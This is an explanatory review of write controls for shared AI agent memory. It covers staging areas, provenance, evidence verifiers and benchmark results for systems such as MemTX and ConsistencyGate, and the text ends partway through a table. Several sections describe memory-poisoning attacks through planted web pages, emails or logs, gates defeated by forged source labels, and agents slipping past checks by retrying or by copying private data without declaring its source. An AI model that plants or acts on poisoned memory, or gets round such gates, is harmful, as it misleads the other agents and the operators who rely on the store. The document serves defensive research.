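# Write controls for shared agent memory: staging, independent validation and contradiction review

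## What shared agent memory is and why writing to it needs control

Shared agent memory is a persistent store that several AI agents write to and read from, or that one agent uses over many sessions. An agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, along with tools to open files, run commands, query databases or send messages. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which the agent interprets its instructions, selects an action, observes the outcome and updates its internal state or memory.

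A language model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, which is lost when the session ends. This hardly matters for a single question, but an agent that looks after a code repository for months, or a group of agents that run a company's servers, would have to rediscover everything each session. Developers therefore give agents a store outside the model, where they record what they find.

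*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information across sessions, points out that when an agent resets after every task, a safety check need only cover that task. If the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls, there is nothing else to inspect. Once the agent keeps a memory, a mistake from last month can affect what it does today.

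### What agents store, and how it reaches another agent

Huang and colleagues use terms from psychology for the contents of long-term memory. Episodic memory records particular events, including what happened, when, where and with what outcome. Semantic memory holds facts that apply beyond the event that produced them, such as which framework a project uses. Procedural memory holds skills and routines, such as the sequence of commands that fixed a failed deployment. An LLM derives most facts and procedures from episodes by summarising the records and keeping what looks reusable. Ding and colleagues argue that a bad procedure can do more damage than a bad fact, because a model may weigh a fact against other evidence, whereas the agent runs a procedure.

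People often have little part in writing an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT users, which found that the system had silently created 96% of them.

An agent reads something such as a log, a web page, a user's message or a tool's output, and an LLM condenses it into a short statement that omits most of the detail. The software saves the statement, typically with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Days later, a second agent starts a task and queries the store. The software compares the query with the saved embeddings and copies the closest few entries into the second agent's context window. The model reads them alongside its instructions, and the agent uses them to plan. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a conventional store of this type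 selects entries only by similarity of meaning. Such a store does not check whether an entry is true, current or meant for the agent that receives it.

Margalit and colleagues, who test their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, propose that a write to a shared store should record more than its content. They define it as

w = (a, c, s, t, p)

where a is the agent that writes, c the content, s the scope (which agents may see it), t its place in time, and p its provenance, the record of who wrote the entry, when, and from which source. They treat a write as a change to the state of a system, since a later write can replace, restrict or contradict it. Their example of why this matters is a customer-support agent that updates a billing record. The change goes on to affect a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard, the routing of other workflows and a compliance audit trail, though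 none of the agents behind those ever spoke to the customer.

Such stores are already in commercial use. GitHub (2026) describes a memory for its Copilot programming assistant that is shared by a coding agent, a code review agent and a command-line agent. What the coding agent learns about a repository can help the review agent. In its public preview announcement, GitHub (2026) says the system checks memories against the current code before use and deletes them after 28 days.

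In a hypothetical case, six operations agents look after a company's servers and share one store. The first agent reads in a log that the billing service runs in region A, one of the company's two data-centre regions, and writes this to the store. Three other agents retrieve the entry and write it back in their own words without checking the log or the service. Later, a fifth agent reports that billing runs in region B. When the sixth agent needs to restart the service, it queries the store for the location and finds four entries for region A and one for region B. All four region A entries come from the first agent's reading of the log.

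### A bad read and a bad write

Memory can mislead an agent even when everything in the store is correct. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in memory systems, describes a case where the store held a user's updated count of bird species, 32, but the search returned an older entry with 27. In a similar case from *MemFail* (2026), a condition was lost. A character writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the search returned a vaguer memory about "certain visits to places", so the model answered "maybe" when the right answer was no. Bad reads like these spoil one answer, but the next query, if worded differently, may find the right entry.

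A bad write can affect later answers as well as the current one, because the error can stay in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) compared write and read errors by injecting them at different stages of a memory system and following each one through to the answer, on 20 scenes from a benchmark of long conversations with images. Of 133 facts distorted as they were written, 80% were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The distortions led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, against 2% after a control edit. When the experiment made the search miss the right entry instead, answers were also wrong in 45% of 289 cases, but memory did not change. The experiment used a single model and ordinary conversations, with no team of agents, so it doesn't show how many later readers one bad entry would reach.

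How long the damage lasts depends on the design of the store. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) put errors into two kinds of memory. MemoryBank continually merges new interactions into a running state, and the error's influence fell steadily as updates arrived. The influence stayed high over long stretches of conversation in the other memory, which kept each interaction as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant. MemClaw keeps each memory as an object with its own writer and date, which helps with tracing errors, but this evidence suggests that separate entries also make errors last longer.

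A control that keeps out true entries also does harm, so a store should not just accept less. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) varied only the memory that a model received, keeping its position and the surrounding text fixed. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a valid memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points, though a large increase is expected there because the questions depended on the missing information.

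### How a bad entry arises

The simplest cause is honest error. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports a case in which the model that writes the memory summarized someone's future plans as an activity already under way, then combined two separately supported facts into a relationship that nothing in the history established. Each source sentence was accurate. Ding and colleagues describe a related risk for agents that write lessons from their own experience, where one failed or misread attempt can become a lasting rule that later reads as established fact. In the billing case, the first agent may have read a log line about a test copy of the service.

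Copying turns one error into many. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) studied an agent whose answers go back into its own memory. The researchers then gave it a verified correction. The store did contain the correction, but descendants of the old answer competed with it for the few places in the search results and crowded it out, and this went on after all writing had stopped. That was one agent echoing itself. A shared store has more writers, which gives more chances to copy, though the experiment does not measure by how much. (How readily agents in a team repeat a false shared entry is a matter for separate experiments.)

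An entry can also be correct when written and go stale later. Margalit and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that one agent updates while another keeps retrieving the old one. A check at the time of writing would have correctly accepted the old address. Billing may also have moved from region A to region B between the two reports, in which case the first and fifth agents were both correct when they reported.

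Loss of scope is harder to spot because the remaining words may all be accurate. If "Billing for European customers runs in region A" becomes "billing runs in region A", the report of region B seems to contradict it, even though the original statement and the report are compatible. Rewriting makes this kind of loss more likely. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked memories through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation and found that the date of an event and its status as planned, uncertain or completed drifted more with each round. A memory can also lose its permission scope. Ding and colleagues warn against summaries that merge records from different users or tasks into one entry with a wider reach than any of its sources.

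Finally, someone may plant an entry on purpose, an attack called memory poisoning that several research teams have demonstrated. The attacker needs no access to the model or the store. Ding and colleagues describe how an attacker can put text in a web page, file or email that an agent will read, and the agent then writes the entry to memory itself. The entry can stay unused until long after the attacker's session has ended. In the billing case, anyone able to write to the log could have supplied region A.

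All of these can appear in the store as the same short sentence about region A, but they need different remedies. A stale entry needs to be replaced with a newer one, an over-broad entry needs its condition restored, and a planted entry requires a search for anything else from the same source. Without provenance, there is no way to tell which remedy applies, and Margalit and colleagues count the loss of provenance as a failure in its own right.

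### How rarely a check stands between writing and use

Researchers have put far more work into retrieving memories than into deciding which ones to accept. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, up to June 2026, and labelled each by the stages of a memory's life it covers. Retrieval appears in 269, writing in 200 and validation in 87. Most of the 87 validate only implicitly, by filtering search results, and have no distinct gate between a write and the live store. The gap looks wider among the 23 works that the survey files under multi-agent and shared state, of which 18 deal with writing and 3 with validation.

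The figure of 87 out of 435 is not the share of systems that have a gate, because a work can carry several labels and the collection includes benchmarks, attack papers and other surveys as well as memory systems. The collection is also not a random sample. It started from 97 works and grew over fifteen rounds of searching, many of which deliberately looked for work on governance (permissions, deletion, recovery and the like). That should, if anything, have turned up more validation work than a neutral search would. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on 82% of the stage labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.58, which Ding and colleagues call moderate. The threefold gap between retrieval and validation very probably holds despite this noise, but the exact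 figure of 3 out of 23 might not.

Ding and colleagues claim that agent memory needs governing where it both persists and has consequences. A store where agents look up where to restart a billing service meets both conditions. Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that most agent memory is disposable, and that a gate only adds overhead if a wrong preference does little harm and the next write will replace it. They accept this for short-lived state.

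Another approach is to check entries when they are read, as GitHub's Copilot memory does. This can catch an entry that went stale after it was written. It works well for code because the repository is available to compare against. It works less well for what a customer said on the telephone, or for a web page that has since changed, and every reader has to repeat the check. A check at the time of writing happens once, while the source is most likely still available. The two approaches catch different failures, so a store with long-lived entries has reason to use both.

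### The path of a write

Ding and colleagues sketch a controlled write in which a new record first goes into a separate tier, and a validation step then promotes it to the live store or rejects it. The steps, with the checks spelled out, are as follows.

1. Propose. An agent turns its observation into a candidate, a proposed entry that shared memory has not yet accepted, and attaches its provenance. The first operations agent submits "billing runs in region A" with a pointer to the log line.
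2. Stage. The system holds the candidate where checks can reach it but other agents do not read it as accepted memory. During this time the three other agents have nothing to copy.
3. Check the evidence. A checker compares the statement with its source, including dates and conditions. Does the log line concern the live billing service, and all of it?
4. Check independence. Further reports count as independent confirmation only if they do not share a source, prompt, tool output or earlier memory with the original. This takes a record of lineage, the chain of earlier entries and sources behind a claim. Three repetitions of the first agent's entry add nothing.
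5. Check for contradictions. The system compares the candidate with what memory already holds. When the fifth agent reports region B, someone or something has to work out whether one report is wrong, whether the service has moved, or whether the two describe different customers.
6. Admit. Admission is the decision that makes a candidate readable by other agents as accepted memory. A candidate that fails a check goes into quarantine, where the system keeps it, unread, for review or a later retest.
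7. Revise. Admission is not final. If billing has moved, region B supersedes region A: the system marks the older entry as replaced and keeps it on record. If the log line was false from the start, the system revokes the entry, and it may also have to find whatever other agents derived from it.

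## Holding new observations in a staging area

Staging protects other agents only if no agent can bypass it. If one operations agent submits new observations to a staging area while the other five write directly to the store, the store is about as exposed as before. The design therefore starts with permissions that define which programs can change shared memory and through which routes.

### Who can write

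The strictest arrangement lets only one component change memory. In Memory-R1, a research system described by Huang and colleagues, that component is a memory manager agent. It compares each newly extracted fact with the current store, then adds an entry, rewrites or merges an existing one, deletes one that new evidence contradicts, or changes nothing. WebCoach, a memory for web-browsing agents, instead restricts when memory can change. It updates its store only after an episode has ended, which keeps out half-finished attempts and acts as a very simple staging area. In the billing case, such a rule would hold back the first agent's note until the agent finished its task, but it would not check whether the log line concerned a test copy.

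Huang and colleagues note that central control can become a bottleneck. The alternative is to let several agents write, each with its own credentials. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a separate role for each agent, with access only to the namespaces (named partitions of the store) that its work requires. If an agent constructs the wrong namespace by mistake, the authorization layer denies the request. AWS warns against stores that every agent can write to by default, but does not object to a shared namespace that someone has designed and authorized, such as a product knowledge base for all support agents.

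Microsoft gives similar advice in its guidance on agent memory and adds that developers should not rely on prompts to enforce these boundaries. An instruction not to write to a partition is only more text in the context window, where a planted instruction can compete with it. Microsoft also wants the write check to confirm that the user intended the memory and to block some content, including passwords, API keys and payment data.

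In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same key in a shared store, with no ownership of writes and the usual rule that the last write wins. In all 20 trials, one agent silently overwrote another. S-Bus is middleware that gives each agent its own key to write to and lets all of them read shared reference material. It also logs which version of an item each agent has read, and rejects a write if that item has since changed. For instance, if an agent drafts a database migration from version 3 of a schema and another agent then updates the schema to version 4, the first agent has to reread the schema and redo the migration.

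Ownership prevents lost writes, but the saved writes can still contradict each other. Khan ran 180 trials in which agents wrote collaboratively to a single key. The final text contradicted itself in every trial with S-Bus on and in 85.6% of trials with it off, because S-Bus preserved all the conflicting contributions. A language model judged the contradictions, and no human checked its judgments. With separate keys, each operations agent could still record region A in its own partition.

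### Covering every route into the store

Users' messages are the obvious source of memory writes, but AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* names three more: tool outputs, messages between agents, and consolidation, the background process that merges or summarizes existing records. A team that validates only what arrives through its public interface does not check these three. In the billing case, nothing arrives through the public interface. The log line is a tool output, and the other agents pick up the claim from one another. A nightly job that merged the five entries into a summary would add another write through consolidation.

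AWS proposes the same layered check on every route. A schema check rejects entries with the wrong type, excessive length or missing fields. A content filter then screens for attempts to plant instructions and for material that breaks the organization's policies, and a contextual check tests whether the input fits the current task. AWS's own memory service extracts long-term memories in the background after an event arrives, so AWS recommends running the filter before the event enters short-term storage and again before consolidation.

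When an entry fails, the system blocks and logs it if it is clearly harmful. If it is ambiguous, the system sends it to a quarantine queue for a human reviewer, with the agent's ID, session ID, time and source attached, and the rest of the pipeline keeps running. AWS also recommends counting passes, blocks and quarantines, and setting an alarm for when rejections rise.

AWS wrote this advice for its customers, based it on its own products, and gives no test results for it. The advice mostly covers malformed and malicious input. The statement "Billing runs in region A" would probably pass every layer whether true or false, because it has the right format, contains no instructions and fits the task.

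Validating every write path is hard in practice. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* ranks memory systems on five levels of maturity and puts a single validation pipeline for all write paths at the fourth. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), written by the developers of a memory product, reports the same difficulty. The product requires an authenticated writer, a policy decision and a durable receipt before a fact can enter the store, but the paper concedes that this is true of the main write path and "not yet of every route into the store". It also reports that no comparable control governed the feedback that changes the agent's behaviour, so a reward signal could shift which memories the search favoured without any admission decision.

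### Rejected entries and the agent's next turn

A gate can reject an entry and still fail to contain it. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes two ways this happens. The rejected entry may leave something behind in the store, or it may reach the agent's next round of reasoning even though the store is clean. In the billing case, a gate could reject "billing runs in region A" while the sentence remains in the first agent's context window. The agent would then restart the service in region A.

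The paper's design, Mediated Write-Path, gives the write credential to a single commit gate instead of the agent's runtime, the program that runs the model and its tools. The runtime can only submit candidates to the gate. The gate's verdict also feeds into the loop in which the agent acts and observes the result, so a rejection affects the next turn as well as the store.

The store passes the test only if a rejected candidate leaves no storage row, no vector entry (the embedding used for search) and no advance in the store's version number. The paper compares this with LateGate, a system that applies the same policy but writes first and rolls back if the gate rejects the candidate. LateGate did eventually remove the stored objects, but the version had already advanced, and probes showed that the rejected candidate had been visible before the rollback. That interval is dangerous in a shared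 store because another agent can copy the entry before it is removed.

Mediated Write-Path left nothing in the store in any of 150 attack trials. Linking the verdict to the agent's loop cut leakage into the next turn from 100% to 0%. The store result mainly confirms that the software works as designed, since a runtime without a credential cannot write. The trials also took place in a controlled setting where the gate had reliable labels for each candidate's source and class.

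The same paper measured what happens when that trust is misplaced. With 20% of labels wrong at random, at least 86.7% of the attacks that depended on labels still left no trace. But when an attacker forged the labels, the protection collapsed. In the tests, the gate also accepted every payload that suited its stated source and contained no suspicious keywords. A false region planted in a billing log meets both conditions.

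### The MemTX staging area, step by step

Mediated Write-Path specifies who may write, but not what happens to a candidate that looks acceptable. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ideas from database design, using software that sits between the agents and the store. Each record holds an entity, an attribute and a value (here, billing service, region and A). It also holds the source, a weight for the source's authority, the permissions, the period for which the claim is valid, the writer's confidence, and links to any parent records.

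A record is always in one of eight states, and a fixed list of transitions governs how it moves between them.

| State | Meaning | The billing claim |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Starting state | The first agent has read the log line |
| TENTATIVE | A staged draft | "Billing runs in region A" awaits its checks |
| VALIDATED | Intermediate state before admission | The claim is on its way into shared memory |
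| COMMITTED | Admitted | Other agents can read and use it |
| ACTION-SAFE | Admitted in a transaction meant for external actions | It can also support an irreversible step |
| QUARANTINED | Failed a check, may be retested | The claim's validity period has run out |
| SUPERSEDED | Replaced by a newer value | Billing has moved to region B |
| REVOKED | Withdrawn permanently | The log line concerned a test copy |

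An agent starts by opening a transaction, which groups a set of reads and writes. At that moment MemTX takes a snapshot, the set of records the agent is allowed to see. One of five isolation levels determines what the snapshot includes. Raw-read exposes everything, including drafts. Committed-read and verified-read are stricter, causally-stable-read also hides any record with an ancestor that faces withdrawal, and action-safe-read shows only ACTION-SAFE records. The level depends on the task's risk tier, which ranges from low to "external-action", for tasks that will have effects outside the system. The operator's software sets the tier and agents have no tool for changing it, so a compromised agent can't choose a weaker level.

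Suppose the first agent stages the region A claim with a confidence of 0.7. The record is now TENTATIVE, and agents that read at committed-read or above don't see it. When the first agent asks to commit, MemTX runs four checks in order.

1. Evidence. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. User input, system input and highly trusted tools fall in that top band.
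2. Validity. The claim's validity period must include the current time.
3. Conflict. MemTX compares the claim with other values for the same entity and attribute, using fixed rules about timing, authority and permissions.
4. Dependencies. None of the claim's ancestors may face a pending revocation.

A record that fails a check goes into quarantine with a machine-readable reason. The region A claim passes all four checks because its confidence exceeds 0.6, its period is current, the store has no other region for billing, and the claim has no parent records. MemTX would admit it even if the log line described a test copy, because none of the checks reopens the log. The evidence check does not verify the agent's stated confidence or the source's authority, so a misreading stated with high confidence passes. A false log line also passes, at any level of confidence, if the operator has given the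 log an authority of 0.9.

Later the fifth agent reports region B. The conflict check decides whether B replaces A. If it does, A becomes SUPERSEDED. If the original claim was false, an agent can revoke it, and MemTX then repairs the records derived from it. *MemTxn* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, instead restores the application's complete earlier state after a fault, because undoing a single key can leave a mixture of old and new state.

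### The gate on irreversible actions

MemTX also puts a gate in front of tools whose effects nobody can take back, such as refunds and outgoing email. The operator decides in advance which tools belong on that list. If restarting billing is on it, the sixth agent's restart goes ahead only under these conditions:

- no TENTATIVE record outside the agent's snapshot is in flight, including any draft of the agent's own;
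- if the transaction is in the external-action tier, its snapshot contains at least one ACTION-SAFE record.

While the region A claim is a draft, the gate blocks the restart and returns the reason. The agent can commit or abandon its own draft, or resolve a conflict, and then try again. As written, the rule applies to any open draft, even one unrelated to billing.

The ACTION-SAFE requirement is weaker than its name suggests, because any one ACTION-SAFE record in the snapshot satisfies it, whatever the subject. For example, an ACTION-SAFE record of a customer's address would satisfy it for a billing restart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule guarantees only that some belief in the store has passed the full pipeline, and that the beliefs behind the action may not have.

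They checked by machine whether their program obeys these rules and found no violations in ten thousand random sequences of operations, or in an exhaustive search of about 5.5 million states with four records and three simultaneous transactions. While checking a related property, they found and fixed a bug in which aborting a transaction failed to repair everything that depended on it. These checks are good evidence that the program follows its rules within those bounds, but they don't show whether the rules keep false claims out.

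### How Li and colleagues tested MemTX

Existing benchmarks did not script several agents writing to one store at the same time, so Li and colleagues wrote their own tests. The main suite has 90 cases, of which 60 are traps and 30 are controls. A trap sets up a corruption that the memory system should stop, and a control is a legitimate task that it should allow, so a system can't score well by blocking everything. The cases fall into six families with ten traps and five controls each:

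- false or polluted tool results;
- out-of-date writes that arrive late;
- reads of unfinished drafts;
- conflicting claims;
- private information copied into shared records;
- withdrawn claims that other records depend on.

Each case is short, with one to three agents and one to four turns. In one trap, a credit analyst agent reads a loan applicant's private credit history and bank statements and drafts an internal assessment. A second agent, which deals with outside partners, then writes a risk score for an investor, lists both private records as the score's parents, and tries to commit it to shared memory. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but MemTX should block the score because it has a wider audience than its sources.

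A fixed set of rules grades every case, with no language model as judge. A case counts as a success only if the right beliefs are in memory, no forbidden action has gone through, every required action and retraction has happened, and no permissions have been violated. The domain tools are simulations that always return the same values.

Five of the eight baselines are Li and colleagues' reimplementations of systems from other papers. The other three are versions of those systems with one MemTX feature added. The strongest baseline overall adds MemTX's cascading revocation to Cordon, a transaction system for agents' tool calls. Li and colleagues ran all nine methods on five models: the open-weight Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Only the memory manager changed between runs.

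Li and colleagues then wrote a hardened suite of 56 cases, with 40 traps and 16 controls. The traps chain several corruptions, such as a new conflict that arrives while an earlier repair is still under way. The team designed each family of traps around one component of MemTX, so that a system without that component cannot defend against those traps.

That design makes it easy to see what each component does, but it heavily favours MemTX because the same team chose the failures, built the defence and reimplemented the competitors. The results show how well MemTX handles the failures it was designed for, but not how common those failures are in a working team of agents or what share of ordinary false claims MemTX would admit.

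### Scores on the two suites

The table compares MemTX with Cordon plus revocation. "Harm" is the share of 24 refund episodes that ended in an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Li and colleagues measured it in a further test by replaying each method's accepted beliefs through the episodes.

| Model | Main suite: MemTX | Main suite: Cordon + revocation | Hardened: MemTX | Hardened: Cordon + revocation | Harm: MemTX | Harm: Cordon + revocation |
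|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% | 0% | 25.0% |

MemTX solved the most cases in the main suite on four of the five models. On GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it solved 68, its lowest score on any model, while Cordon plus revocation solved 70, a statistical tie. The differences between MemTX and the baselines were statistically significant in the other 39 comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated the main suite three times on the three open models with more random output, and MemTX came first every time. They ran the two OpenAI models only once each.

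Despite the tie, MemTX caused less harm. With GPT-5.5, it completed all 24 refund episodes without harm, whereas Cordon plus revocation completed half and caused harm in a quarter. No baseline reached zero harm on any model. MemTX did not achieve this by refusing more actions, since all nine methods allowed between 91.1% and 97.8% of legitimate ones.

TOKI, a system that resolves contradictions when memory is written, caught nearly as many bad values as MemTX, and with GPT-5.5 it caught more (96.7% against 92.2%). It still caused harm in 25% to 50% of the refund episodes. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that resolving conflicts at write time isn't enough without staging, the action gate and repair of dependent records. The finding supports them, but 24 episodes from one domain are weak evidence for a general rule.

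On the hardened suite, MemTX scored highest with every model, but its lead with Qwen2.5-14B was too small to be significant. That model performed poorly with every method. Its best baseline, at 44.6%, was Verified Concurrency, a system for preventing conflicts between simultaneous agents, with MemTX's action gate added.

### Which parts did the work

Li and colleagues removed one component of MemTX at a time and reran the suites. On the main suite, removing the conflict check, the rule that a record inherits its parents' permissions, or the repair of dependent records lowered the score by about eleven percentage points each. Removing the action gate, the rule that hides drafts, or the snapshots made no visible difference on that suite. On the hardened suite, each of these last three was the only defence against one family of traps. Without the gate, for example, MemTX failed every case in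 which an agent acts after a stale write.

A separate test gives the most direct evidence for staging. Li and colleagues replayed the main suite with scripted agents instead of a language model and varied only the isolation level. When agents could read drafts, task success was 68.9%, and there was about one bad read for every nine cases. When they could read only admitted records (committed-read), success rose to 80.0% and there were no bad reads. Stricter levels had no further measurable effect, so the benefit on these cases came from hiding drafts.

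The evidence threshold had even less effect. Varying the required confidence from 0.3 to 0.6 changed no safety score, and since no record in the suites had a confidence below 0.3, the lowest setting amounted to no check. Above 0.6, MemTX began to block legitimate entries on the main suite. Removing the validity check or the dependency check also left the scripted scores unchanged. Of the four checks at commit, only the conflict check visibly affected the results. Li and colleagues describe the evidence check as a lightweight first line of defence and say that they did not tune its constants, so someone building a similar system has no reason to treat 0.6 and 0.9 as tested values.

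### Where every method failed

In one family of hardened cases, an agent copies private content into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every method, including MemTX, failed all of these cases on every model. MemTX can stop private information from spreading when the agent names the private record as a parent, as in the loan example. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the content without declaring a parent, so the permission check had nothing to inspect. The same weakness may partly explain the poor result for GPT-5.5 on the main suite. MemTX enforced permissions perfectly on that suite with the other four models but scored 88.9% with GPT-5.5, the same as systems without a permission check.

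The billing claim's lineage is therefore only as reliable as the agents' declarations. If the second agent restates region A without declaring its source, MemTX treats the restatement as a new observation with no parents.

An agent also got past MemTX's protection against out-of-date writes by retrying. MemTX correctly aborted the first attempt, but the retry ran in a new transaction whose snapshot already contained the newer value. MemTX therefore no longer treated the old write as late and fell back on comparing the authority of the sources. On three of the five models, no method stopped any stale value in this family of cases.

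Staging also leaves a gap before the commit, because an agent can act on what it has just read before it is accepted as memory. MemTX missed six cases in the scripted run of the hardened suite. In four of them, a polluted tool result led to an irreversible action within a single staging window, before there was any commit to inspect. This resembles the leakage that Mediated Write-Path tries to prevent.

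### The price of the strictest gate

In their main experiments with language models, Li and colleagues used only low- and medium-risk transactions, so the requirement for an ACTION-SAFE record never applied. The scores above therefore reflect a weaker gate than the full design. They assessed the overhead of the full gate separately, once with every transaction in the external-action tier and once with only the cases whose prompts name an irreversible tool in that tier.

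How much the stricter gate reduced success depended on the state of the store. When the existing records already counted as ACTION-SAFE, the gate changed results by at most one case on the four stronger models. In a new store, whose records had not yet matured, placing every transaction in the strictest tier kept agents from seeing the records they needed. Every model then succeeded on 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 cases in the hardened suite, with GPT-5.5 falling from 52 successes to 35. On the main suite, the loss ranged from eight cases on Qwen3-8B to none on some of the other models.

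Applying the strict tier only to tasks that called for an irreversible tool lost far fewer cases. With a new store, the loss was at most four cases on the main suite, and on the hardened suite the stronger models gained up to three because the gate now blocked some of the trap actions. Qwen2.5-14B again did worse, losing four to six hardened cases across the two kinds of store. An operator who wants the strict gate would do better to reserve it for those tasks and to get a basic set of records through the full pipeline first.

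MemTX added modest overhead, using up to 14% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the baselines. The largest excess was on Qwen2.5-14B, at 13,150 per case against 10,720 to 12,054 for the other methods. MemTX was also slightly slower than the slowest baseline on two models, taking 26.8 seconds per case against 24.9 on Qwen2.5-14B and 12.3 against 11.6 on GLM-4.7-Flash, although Li and colleagues describe its latency as within the baselines' range. These times cover automatic checks in cases of at most four turns, so they exclude the longer delay when a candidate has to wait for a second source or a human reviewer.

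## Checking a proposed memory against its evidence

MemTX's evidence check compares a number supplied by the writing agent with a fixed threshold, without reopening the log. A verifier is a program, usually a language model, that does reopen the log and judges whether the evidence it is given supports a candidate memory. For "billing runs in region A", that evidence could be the single log line, the surrounding log, or everything the first agent had seen before it wrote.

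### Supported, true, and still true later

People can take a verifier's "yes" to mean that the claim appears in the source, that it is true, or that it will still be true in later tasks. For example, a log may contain a false entry that billing runs in region A because someone planted it. The entry may also be correct today but become outdated when billing moves next week. A verifier that sees only the log can check whether the claim appears there, but it can't determine whether the claim is true or will remain so.

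*MemTxn* includes an example in which the evidence supports a false memory. A benchmark gave the citizenship of Cédric Klapisch, a French film director, first as France and then as Malaysia. The benchmark counts the latest statement as correct, so the MemTxn system scored full marks for answering "Malaysia" and an ordinary search system scored zero for answering "France". The paper claims only that its system follows the cited source and the stated order of events.

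Whether a memory is good enough also depends on its use. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out that the measures memory systems usually compute, such as relevance, don't account for the action a memory will support. Its method verifies a stored claim for a particular action and lets the agent decline to act instead of accepting or rejecting the claim. A thinly supported claim about region A might be enough for a status dashboard but not for a restart.

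### From a score to a decision

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a simple gate. It asks a language model how strongly the source supports a candidate, on a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It repeats the question K times and averages the answers:

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The gate admits the candidate if p is at least a threshold τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Suppose the model scores the region A claim at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.82, so the gate admits the claim. If the log line mentioned only European customers, the scores might be 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The average would be 0.58, so the gate would reject the claim.

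A faster version asks the model one yes/no question and compares the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". It takes about 25 milliseconds per candidate instead of about 300, but Zhang and Li recommend it only for short, structured sources.

The first test of the gate used synthetic texts, with one false candidate for every true one. With Llama 4 Scout, 14.0% of admitted candidates were false at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.3% at 0.7. With Llama 3.3 70B, 0.2% were false at every threshold. Raising K from 1 to 10 improved this share by less than 1.5 percentage points on any model, so asking the same model again adds little.

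This figure is the false share of admissions, the fraction of admitted candidates that should have been rejected. Zhang and Li also tested the gate on 50 pairs of statements from long, real conversations. They made the false statement in each pair by changing one detail of the true one, such as the country someone had moved from. With Qwen2.5-32B, the main model, the false share rose from 1.2% on the synthetic texts to 34.1% on these pairs. The gate also admitted only 58% of the true statements, even though the researchers had already placed the correct versions in the memory it searches for support. These figures imply that it admitted 29 of the 50 true statements and 15 of the 50 false ones.

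On 41 pairs from shorter conversations, where people state facts about themselves directly, the gate admitted 93% of the true statements. By the same calculation, it also admitted 22 of the 41 false ones. Zhang and Li attribute the rejection of true statements to evidence that is implicit or scattered over many turns, and they recommend the gate for documents and tool outputs rather than conversation.

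### What the verifier sees

The narrowest evidence for a proposed memory is the passage its writer cites. MemTxn checks the proposed value against this passage without a language model, by requiring every word of the value to appear there in the same order. On 12 source items not used in development, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 corrupted ones. A gate based on a Qwen model accepted 72 of the corrupted values and rejected 3 of the supported ones.

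The rule got a perfect score largely because MemTxn made the corrupted values by inserting negations, reordering words and substituting words from outside the source, which are the changes the rule targets. The rule would reject "one month" if the passage had "30 days", and it would accept "region A" from a log line about a test copy because those words appear in the line.

A citation can also omit existing evidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* audited 400 unedited memories that language models had written from two collections of long conversations. For each memory, it compared the cited passages alone with a wider view, made up of those passages plus up to 12 others that a keyword search found earlier in the conversation. The audit excluded everything that came after the memory was written and did not count earlier memories as independent evidence.

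Each memory was broken into "obligations", the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the memory to be valid. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Two separate instances of a model judged whether the evidence passages established or refuted each obligation. When they disagreed, an adjudicator decided without knowing which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they sampled.

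The cited passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. The wider history supplied the missing support for about 60% of these, so the fault in most cases was the citation. Checking the wider history could also show that a seemingly well-supported memory was wrong. One memory stated that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months, and its cited passages seemed to support this, but in the wider history the four months referred to the piano.

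### The admission test with more history

The researchers then had three models decide which of the 391 memories with settled labels to admit. The history supported 313 of these memories and did not support the other 78. Each model judged the memories from the citations alone, then from the wider history, and then from the wider history with the obligations listed in the prompt.

| Model | Evidence and question | Supported memories admitted | Of these, memories with incomplete citations | Unsupported memories admitted |
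|---|---|---|---|---|
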